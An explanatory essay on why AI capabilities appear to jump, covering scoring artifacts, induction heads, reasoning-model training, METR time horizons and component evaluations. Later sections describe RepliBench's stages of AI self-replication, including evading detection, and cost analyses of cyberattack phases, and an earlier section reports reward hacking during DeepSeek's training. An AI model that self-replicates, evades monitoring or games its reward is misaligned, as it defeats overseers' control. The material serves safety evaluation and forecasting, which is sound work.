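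Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, help explain why the predictions differ. They assume that combining skills is transitive, so a model that can combine A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. A few new links can then join large clusters and make many combinations possible at once. Arora and Goyal do not assume this, so in their theory combinations improve only as fast as the error rate falls. They also measure something different, the number of skills a model can combine at a given error rate, so one model could fit both theories.

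Transitivity works well in the artificial language because its classes share no properties, so a chain never leads from a lawyer to a telephone. In ordinary language, lawyers and telephones can both be old, so following every chain would imply that telephones can be stoic because lawyers can. A percolation threshold therefore seems more likely in subjects with strict categories than in language as a whole.

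### Three subcircuits of an induction head

Okawa and colleagues' formula assumes that a network learns each component independently, but research on induction heads shows how components can delay one another. An induction head is a small circuit that copies patterns from context. If a text mentions "Dr Okonkwo" and later has "Dr" again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Okonkwo" next. Such circuits may underlie much of language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

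In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters for the network to label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the answer had to come from the sequence itself. At first the network was right half the time, because it had learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

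The circuit behind this jump has three interacting subcircuits. The first attaches information about each character to the label that follows it, the second matches the repeated character to its earlier appearance, and the third copies the label to the output. To find out how they interact, Singh and colleagues supplied some of them in perfect working order from the start of training, a technique they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest:

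| Supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First subcircuit | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First subcircuit and matching | Smoothly, without a plateau |
| First subcircuit and copying | Almost smoothly |

A simplified version of their mathematical model explains the plateau. Suppose the output depends on the product of three strengths, one for each subcircuit, each starting at 0.1 and needing to reach 1. Raising one strength to 0.2 raises the product from 0.001 to 0.002. If the other two were already at 1, the same step would raise the product from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain 100 times as large. Training changes a network most where a change reduces the error most, so the three subcircuits improve very slowly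 while all are weak. As each one grows stronger, the others improve faster.

In the image experiment, the model learned shape and size well before colour. But when subcircuits develop together, an investigator trying to predict a jump might not find any finished component beforehand.

The part that causes the delay can also vary with the data. Singh and colleagues found that using more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, while using more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the jump, so one could not tell from its timing alone which part was late. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

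The networks usually formed several induction heads, and removing any one of them made almost no difference. The strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, as did the other heads together. In Mackie's terms, the heads were alternative routes to the same ability. A researcher who removed one head at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered, just as the simple test of causation fails when there is a back-up cause.

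### One fact that unlocks many inferences

A model can also lack a composite capability because its training data don't determine the right answer, and more training on the same data will not reliably fix this. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied this in artificial worlds where each relation is a fixed movement through space, like "three miles north". In one experiment, networks learned two maps separately, with no information about where one lay relative to the other. On average, the networks correctly answered at most one of the 80 questions that compared places on different maps.

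Rydel then added a single fact connecting a place on one map to a place on the other. After 30,000 more passes through the training data, the networks averaged 78 to 80 correct answers, depending on how many layers they had. Identical networks trained for just as long without the new fact still averaged less than one. The fact had such a large effect because it fixed the position of the whole second map, and so completed many of Rothman's pies at once.

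The theory treats each training fact as an equation. The data determine an inference only if every solution that fits all the equations agrees on it. The "spectral" part of the theory deals with how long the network takes to learn such an inference. It splits the training data into components that the network learns at different speeds, depending on how strongly the data express each one. In the simplest networks, the error in each component shrinks exponentially at its own rate. Rydel used these rates to predict, to within one testing interval, when most inferences would appear.

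A network that is learning slowly can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks a necessary fact. Researchers can use the theory to tell the two apart by examining the training data, but the theory applies to simple linear networks with known rules, and nobody yet knows whether it extends to language models.

Even a decisive fact took time to have its full effect. Networks with three layers needed a median of 2,250 passes to answer 72 of the 80 questions, and the simplest networks needed about 24,000. In the meantime, 468 of the 600 networks got wrong at least one fact they had already learned, and all but one of those networks recovered. Okawa and colleagues' assumption that a network never forgets a component is therefore a simplification.

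### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) objected that many of the reported jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

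Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *q*. If the answer has *L* tokens and the score counts it only when every token is right, the probability of success is about *q*^*L*:

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but its curves look much like the published jumps. A small test makes the jumps look even sharper. A model that gets each token right a quarter of the time will get about one five-token answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

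Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. Performance jumped when they counted fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the corrections each answer needed. With a larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on fully correct answers. They also found that over 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved one of two scores, exact match or multiple choice. They produced new jumps in image recognition by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

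One reply is that some tasks are all-or-nothing. A ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For such tasks the strict score is the right measure, and the jump is real for anyone who uses the model. The objection is still useful to forecasters, because they can use accuracy per token as a warning while the strict score is near zero.

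Softer scores can also mislead. Lubana and colleagues point out that for the sum 10 + 11, counting wrong digits gives the answers 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also questions whether this kind of score measures skill at arithmetic, and lists other tasks in which jumps remain.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The Brier score, one of the smooth alternatives that Schaeffer and colleagues used, measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores half that, 0.75,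 even though it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Conjunction in the score and in the ability

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Suppose, for example, that a model gets each digit of a two-digit answer right half the time, independently of the other, and that training raises its accuracy to 90% on the first digit, the second or both. If only complete answers count, the score rises from 25% to 45% with either improvement and to 81% with both. The joint gain of 56 points is 16 more than the two separate 20-point gains combined, and this excess is the interaction contrast. If each correct digit earns half a mark, the same answers give an interaction contrast of zero. The conjunction therefore comes from the scoring rule, since learning one digit does nothing to help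 the model with the other.

With induction heads, the conjunction is in the ability itself, not just in how it is scored. The loss, a continuous measure, also fell suddenly, and supplying one subcircuit changed how quickly the network learned the others, a dependence that would remain under any score. The small blue triangle is a mixed case because the score multiplied three probabilities, but the probability for colour also rose late.

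Rescoring the same outputs is an easy first test, but a jump that remains under one new score does not prove that the model's internal workings changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for internal measures that move before the visible jump. A forecaster can extrapolate accuracy per token if the conjunction is only in the score, but has to know the ability's components if the conjunction is in the ability itself.

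### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Strict scoring can create jumps, but a smooth score can also hide them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that sudden improvements happen throughout training but disappear when researchers average the loss over all the data. The researchers tracked the loss on each example and split each change by the direction in which the network's adjustable numbers had moved. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the examples' ordinary loss curves fell into groups by digit position, but only the split curves also revealed carrying. An example that needs several skills can therefore show several breakthroughs while the total loss falls smoothly.

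In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied the role of chance by training hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size but with different random starting points mostly either succeeded or failed. No network below a minimum size succeeded. Above that size, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, even though a chart with one network at each size could show a sudden jump.

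They found the same split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A good score on MMLU requires knowing the answers and giving them in the right format. Zhao and colleagues reset the upper layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news and MMLU questions:

| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores across 80 runs |
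|---|---|
| 5% | Most near zero |
| 10% | One group near zero, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the main jump came from learning the answer format, and many of the successful models had recovered little knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, a model three times the size scored about 25% or more in every run. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring did not create them.

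These results partly support both sides, because an individual model can acquire an ability abruptly, as Wei and colleagues' definition suggests, while the probability of acquiring it rises smoothly with scale. Okawa and colleagues' formula likewise gives a smooth curve across many runs and a jump in each one. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely an ability is at each model size, rather than at what size it will appear. A developer who trains only one model of each size could see the jump early or late by chance.

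Other recent evidence also suggests that strict scoring does not fully explain abrupt jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the range of its vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

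There is much less evidence from large models. The larger Qwen model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues reset its upper layers because training language models repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much. A comparable experiment on a frontier model would require training it dozens of times, and apparently nobody has published one.

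## Reasoning models and the capability gains of 2024 to 2026

Researchers have used experiments on smaller models to separate the causes of one of the largest recent gains in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME, an American exam for strong high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74%.

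### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

A reasoning model starts as a pretrained language model. Its developer then gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or programming tasks with test cases. The model writes out its working and an answer, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of working that led to right answers. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

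DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. An automatic check gave each answer a reward *r*, and the training procedure compared that reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

*A* = (*r* − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes an answer more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during this training, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, often after the word "wait", though nobody had shown it how to check its work.

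If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. The same training therefore teaches much more to a model that is already right now and then:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that at least one of 16 is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 15.6% | 93% |

Making up for a weak starting model takes many more attempts. A model that is right 0.1% of the time would need about 2,700 attempts at each question, instead of 16, to have the same 93% chance of at least one correct answer.

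### Four candidate component causes

The gain seems to have required a strong pretrained model, problems with checkable answers, reinforcement learning that stays stable over a long training run, and enough compute for long answers, all together. Calling these component causes is an inference from Rothman's model. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek describes them that way, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

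DeepSeek wanted checkable problems because models learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that judges their reasoning, a problem known as reward hacking. When DeepSeek later used such judges to make the finished R1 model more helpful, it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use led to reward hacking. OpenAI's results are consistent with larger gains on checkable problems. People who compared answers from an early version of o1 and GPT-4o strongly preferred o1's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks, where a computer can't easily check an answer.

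DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of 10,400 in training, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that step. The old limit had evidently been restricting accuracy, so changing that one setting was enough to cause a jump. In OpenAI's charts, by contrast, o1's accuracy rises smoothly with both training compute and time spent thinking. Compute for long answers can therefore improve accuracy smoothly or suddenly, depending on whether the developer adds it gradually or in one step.

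Several teams have since applied different training to the same pretrained models, which helps to separate the other factors. The scores below are for AIME 2024. They come from *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system, and from a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

| Starting model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
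| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain reinforcement learning | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning with DAPO's five changes | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of R1's written reasoning | 72.6% |
| MiMo-7B | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |

Plain reinforcement learning raised the first model's score from near zero to 30%, so DAPO's changes were needed only to reach 50%. The largest gain from a single change, eight points, came from skipping questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt or on none.

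Reliable training was still rare in early 2025. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several small models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, and found a robust gain in only one. For one of the others, gains of 10 to 15% had been reported. An AIME exam has only 15 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by nearly seven percentage points, and a lucky run can easily look like progress.

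A pretrained model can be strong without being large. MiMo, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 7 billion parameters and did better with reinforcement learning than Qwen models more than four times its size. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, and its method worked only with larger ones, so a forecaster might have wrongly concluded that reasoning required more than 16 billion. The component cause must be an ability of the pretrained model, which size predicts only roughly.

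Imitation, usually called distillation, is another way to produce the same ability. It gave the highest score in the table without any reinforcement learning on the smaller model. But it requires an existing reasoning model to imitate, so it could not have produced the first one. It affects forecasts of how quickly an ability will spread after it first appears.

These results do not show which factor arrived last. Researchers had used reinforcement learning on checkable problems since 2022, but the gains stopped after a few rounds. Pretrained models may have been too weak, or nobody may have paid for a long enough run. DeepSeek came close to o1's score within four months, which suggests most of the factors were already available outside OpenAI. As with AlexNet, the missing factor may have been somebody willing to try the combination at full scale.

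### What the pretrained model has to supply

The clearest evidence of a conjunction comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first, but after identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

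Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon approaches that were failing, set itself smaller goals and work backwards from the target. Llama seldom did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama briefly on examples of these behaviours, which they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning:

| What Llama saw first | Result after reinforcement learning |
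|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Examples of the behaviours | As good as Qwen, or better |
| Examples of the behaviours, all with wrong answers | The same as with right answers |

Extra length did not help without the behaviours, and correct examples worked no better than wrong ones. The examples with empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it already had. The experiment therefore added the suspected factor to a model that lacked it and removed it from a model that had it. Gandhi and colleagues also got Llama to match Qwen by pretraining it further on mathematical documents rewritten to display the behaviours. Similar documents without the behaviours made little difference.

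Llama still reached 30% without the behaviours, so they are component causes of a high score but not of every improvement. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters used most of the behaviours more often than the small one but rarely abandoned a failing approach, so enlarging a model does not reliably add the missing behaviours. The experiments concern small models and a single game, and other behaviours might matter more in programming.

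Researchers have also disagreed about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@128 of 92%. If training raises its success on a single attempt from 2% to 90%, users will see a large gain, but pass@128 will rise only from 92% to nearly 100%.

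Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that both sides can be right. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what was in each model's training data. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. On these problems, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of single attempts but not pass@128. When reinforcement learning instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42%. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to be useful for training, as one would expect if nearly every attempt failed.

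In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data that consisted of simple problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Half of the later reinforcement learning used the new context. Reinforcement learning failed in that context when the share was 0% or 0.1%, but at 1% it worked even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of early exposure was therefore a component cause, with a threshold between 0.1% and 1%. Nobody has measured the corresponding threshold for a frontier model, whose pretraining data are far more varied.

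### Measuring ability in human working time

AIME is now too easy to measure progress in current models, so many forecasters use METR's time horizon instead. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

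If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, METR's curve for the probability of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A 50% success rate also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of competent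 people new to the project, and the tasks are tidier than most real work.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

The time horizon rose steadily through the arrival of reasoning models, with no obvious break. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, suggest that this steadiness hides two separate waves of progress. They propose that:

*horizon* = γ₁ × *base* × (1 + γ₂ × *reasoning*)

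Here *base* is the ability of a model without reasoning training, *reasoning* is what that training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Both abilities follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. If reasoning starts to rise quickly as base ability levels off, the product can look like uninterrupted exponential growth.

The two factors are complements, but only the base model is useful on its own. Suppose a base model has a horizon of 10 minutes. If a better base model alone doubles it to 20 minutes and reasoning alone multiplies it by five to 50, both together multiply it by ten to 100. The interaction contrast is 100 − 20 − 50 + 10 = 40 minutes, although it would be zero on a logarithmic scale.

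Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They placed the inflection point, after which growth on an S-curve slows, in November 2024 for base ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. They concluded that progress would soon level off without another breakthrough, but they offer this as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend, not as a firm forecast.

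The fit is weak evidence for two factors. The formula's average squared error is 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but a single S-curve has an error of 27. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the errors are not strictly comparable because they fitted the curves in different ways, and the two-factor formula has more adjustable numbers than METR's. METR objects to S-curves in general because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

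Later models soon ruled out the single S-curve. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours. An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, so its ceiling was about four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

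The two-factor formula underestimated progress, but so did METR's original trend. Doubling o3's time horizon of 110 minutes every seven months gives about six hours by April 2026. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Ge and colleagues' projection stays close to the exponential one until July 2026, so results from before then cannot show which is more accurate.

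The formula also allows a sharper test, because it implies that the horizon stays below four times the formula's value for June 2026. Reasoning ability reaches half its maximum at its inflection point in June 2026, so its later growth must multiply the horizon by less than two. Base ability is already past half its maximum by then, so the same limit applies to it. Exponential growth with a seven-month doubling time would pass the fourfold limit by August 2027.

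METR's current tasks can't show whether progress reached a plateau in 2026, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and has added no models to the chart since May. Other evidence makes a plateau unlikely, notably AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem in September and METR's October estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Ge and colleagues could reply that a third breakthrough has begun. But that reply could explain away any result unless they measured base ability and reasoning separately and showed that each was levelling off.

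Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it took people. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but hardly at all across tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

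A steady improvement in ability can cause a jump in the time horizon as a model crosses the flat stretch. This mainly affects the generation of models around GPT-4, just before reasoning models appeared. It does not make the single S-curve fit, since two hours and 12 hours both lie beyond the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they plotted their own estimates of ability on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they warn that the relationship could change again for tasks longer than those METR has now. Another flat stretch would make ordinary progress look like a jump, while a steep stretch would make it look like the plateau that Ge and colleagues expect.

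### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

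Some sceptics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar scores. This was partly because some of the tests used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Scores on several older benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show the difference.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The published counts don't show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the funding, because both changed together. In curl, a widely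 used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The jump in exploitation is real, but it may have come from a missing factor or from Mythos Preview being better at most things. On Anthropic's general index, the model was about four months ahead of trend, which leaves about three of the seven months for anything specific to cybersecurity. Since the seven-month estimate could be as low as three, general improvement may account for the whole jump.

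A forecast made before METR's measurement supports the same conclusion. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used the model's general scores to predict a time horizon of 16 hours, and METR's estimate was at least that. *Over eight months of progress in two* had extrapolated the apparent speed-up and predicted 87 hours, which is outside METR's interval. The measurement is not a clean test of either forecast, because METR measured the early version of the model and its tasks cannot reliably distinguish horizons above 16 hours. But the result can be explained without assuming an ability that general scores had missed.

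*5 Takes on Mythos* instead interprets the jump as a threshold effect. An exploit usually works only if every step works, so a modest gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the overall success rate, as it can for long answers under strict scoring. Earlier models could rarely get a target to run code of the attacker's choosing, and Mythos Preview often could, which is consistent with a threshold effect. All-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI also found large jumps on tests that give credit for partial progress. These tests reduce the effect of strict scoring but don't remove it, since a model that fails an early stage may never reach the later ones.

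Testing models only a few times can also exaggerate a threshold. In one simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole exercise in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 35% chance of failing all ten, so some of the other models may already have been able to complete it.

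The change may also be partly that people could more easily get the model to use its abilities. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt, whereas earlier models needed long, detailed instructions. The article adds that Mythos had fewer guardrails. If earlier models scored badly because they refused or were poorly prompted, the missing factor was compliance or good prompting, and the ability itself may have grown smoothly. Testers could check this by giving the older models the best prompts available and counting refusals separately from failures.

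Evidence for a missing component would have to resemble Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators would divide the benchmark tasks into stages and test an older model on each. If the model did well on every stage but one, and could complete whole tasks when given that stage's result, the ability to do that stage was the missing component. If each result they supplied improved its performance only a little, general progress would be the better explanation.

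Anthropic could also test the versions it saved between the early Mythos Preview and the April one. If those versions share a pretrained model, its size and pretraining data belong to the causal field and cannot explain differences in their scores. If scores rose abruptly from one version to the next, whatever changed in training at that point would be a candidate cause, as the longer answer limit is for R1-Zero. If scores rose gradually, the jump in Epoch AI's index would be largely a result of the time between releases.

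## Testing component abilities before the whole appears

Comparing saved versions of a model can help explain a jump after it has happened. To predict a jump, evaluators need tests that detect progress while the model still fails at the whole task.

### Two models that both score zero

Suppose a model must get through five independent stages to complete a task. One model succeeds at four of the stages 90% of the time, but at the fifth only 1% of the time. Another succeeds at every stage 20% of the time. The first model completes the whole task in 0.66% of attempts, and the second in 0.03%. In a test of 20 attempts, the first has an 88% chance of scoring zero and the second a 99% chance, so evaluators would probably see no difference between them. But if a new training method raised each model's success rate on one weak stage to 90%, the first would complete the task 59% of the time and the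 second only 0.14%.

Testing each stage separately would quickly tell the two models apart. Evaluators therefore work out how a model, or a person using one, could reach a harmful result, list what each step requires and write a test for each requirement. In Rothman's terms, they are trying to identify every slice of the pie and check which are present, although this comparison is an inference and evaluators do not usually describe their work that way.

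### Splitting self-replication into tasks

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. They cover obtaining the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that define it), acquiring money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one task, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

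AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The five best models of that period did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access.

Evaluators can learn little about the whole ability from the average score on its components. If a model succeeded at each of four necessary stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. If its success rates were instead 95%, 95%, 45% and 5%, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four in only 2%. A model cannot complete the whole more often than it completes its weakest necessary stage, so evaluators learn more from the lowest score than from the average. The 2025 scores are also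 well over a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and a real attempt would also require several actions in sequence without being detected. A model that passes each test alone might be detected when it carries out the whole sequence. A list of separate tasks can therefore easily leave out one component, the ability to avoid detection.

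A low score can also mislead, because some models may not need every stage. An open-weight model would not have to obtain its weights from a protected server, since anyone can download them. In Mackie's terms, it has a different route, and a test of that stage would underestimate how close it was to the full ability.

### The expensive stages of a cyberattack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) chose which parts of an attack to test by looking at cost. Their team at Google DeepMind used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven common types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. They divided an attack into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final aim.

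Ten security experts at Google then estimated how many working days a colleague of average skill, without AI, would need to repeat each phase of 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. "Weaponization", or preparing the tools for an attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and averaged 36% of the cost. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Installation, in which the attacker gains a lasting presence on the target's machines, was a bottleneck in only two and averaged 3%.

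For an attacker who can afford every phase, the costs add up, so AI that made weaponization free would lower the average cost of an attack by about a third. For an attacker who cannot complete one of the phases, the phases work together as in Rothman's model, and help with the missing phase could turn certain failure into success. The framework therefore suits skilled attackers better than novices, who could be stopped by a phase that costs an expert little. It also starts from attacks that people have carried out, whereas AI could make a different sequence of phases worthwhile.

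For the tests themselves, the team used 50 unpublished challenges in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model passed 40% of the tests of avoiding detection but only about 6% of the tests of exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that avoiding detection depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They add that evaluators had paid much more attention to exploitation than to phases such as avoiding detection, so an ability could have been growing while few people measured it.

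By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, a larger kind of model than Flash, had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, apparently the same 12, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved none of 13 newer challenges from beginning to end. Evaluators had thus replaced a test that was almost too easy with one that again produced a zero, and that score alone doesn't show whether the model failed at the first step of each challenge or the last.

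### Credit for partial progress

Evaluators can avoid uninformative zeros by scoring each step. One AISI test simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, and the institute reports the average number of steps each model completes as well as whether it finishes. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can repeat published research in the social and behavioural sciences, uses much finer scoring. It has only 39 cases, so with all-or-nothing scoring one more success would raise the score by 2.6 percentage points. The benchmark divides the work into three stages with 3,128 checkpoints in all, or about 80 per case, so even an agent that never completes a case can show improvement.

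Partial credit also has a weakness, because steps differ in difficulty. A model that improves from 10 steps to 28 out of 32 seems close to completing the task, but step 29 may require an ability it does not have. And if a model is stuck at step 11, its score does not measure whether it could do the 21 steps that follow.

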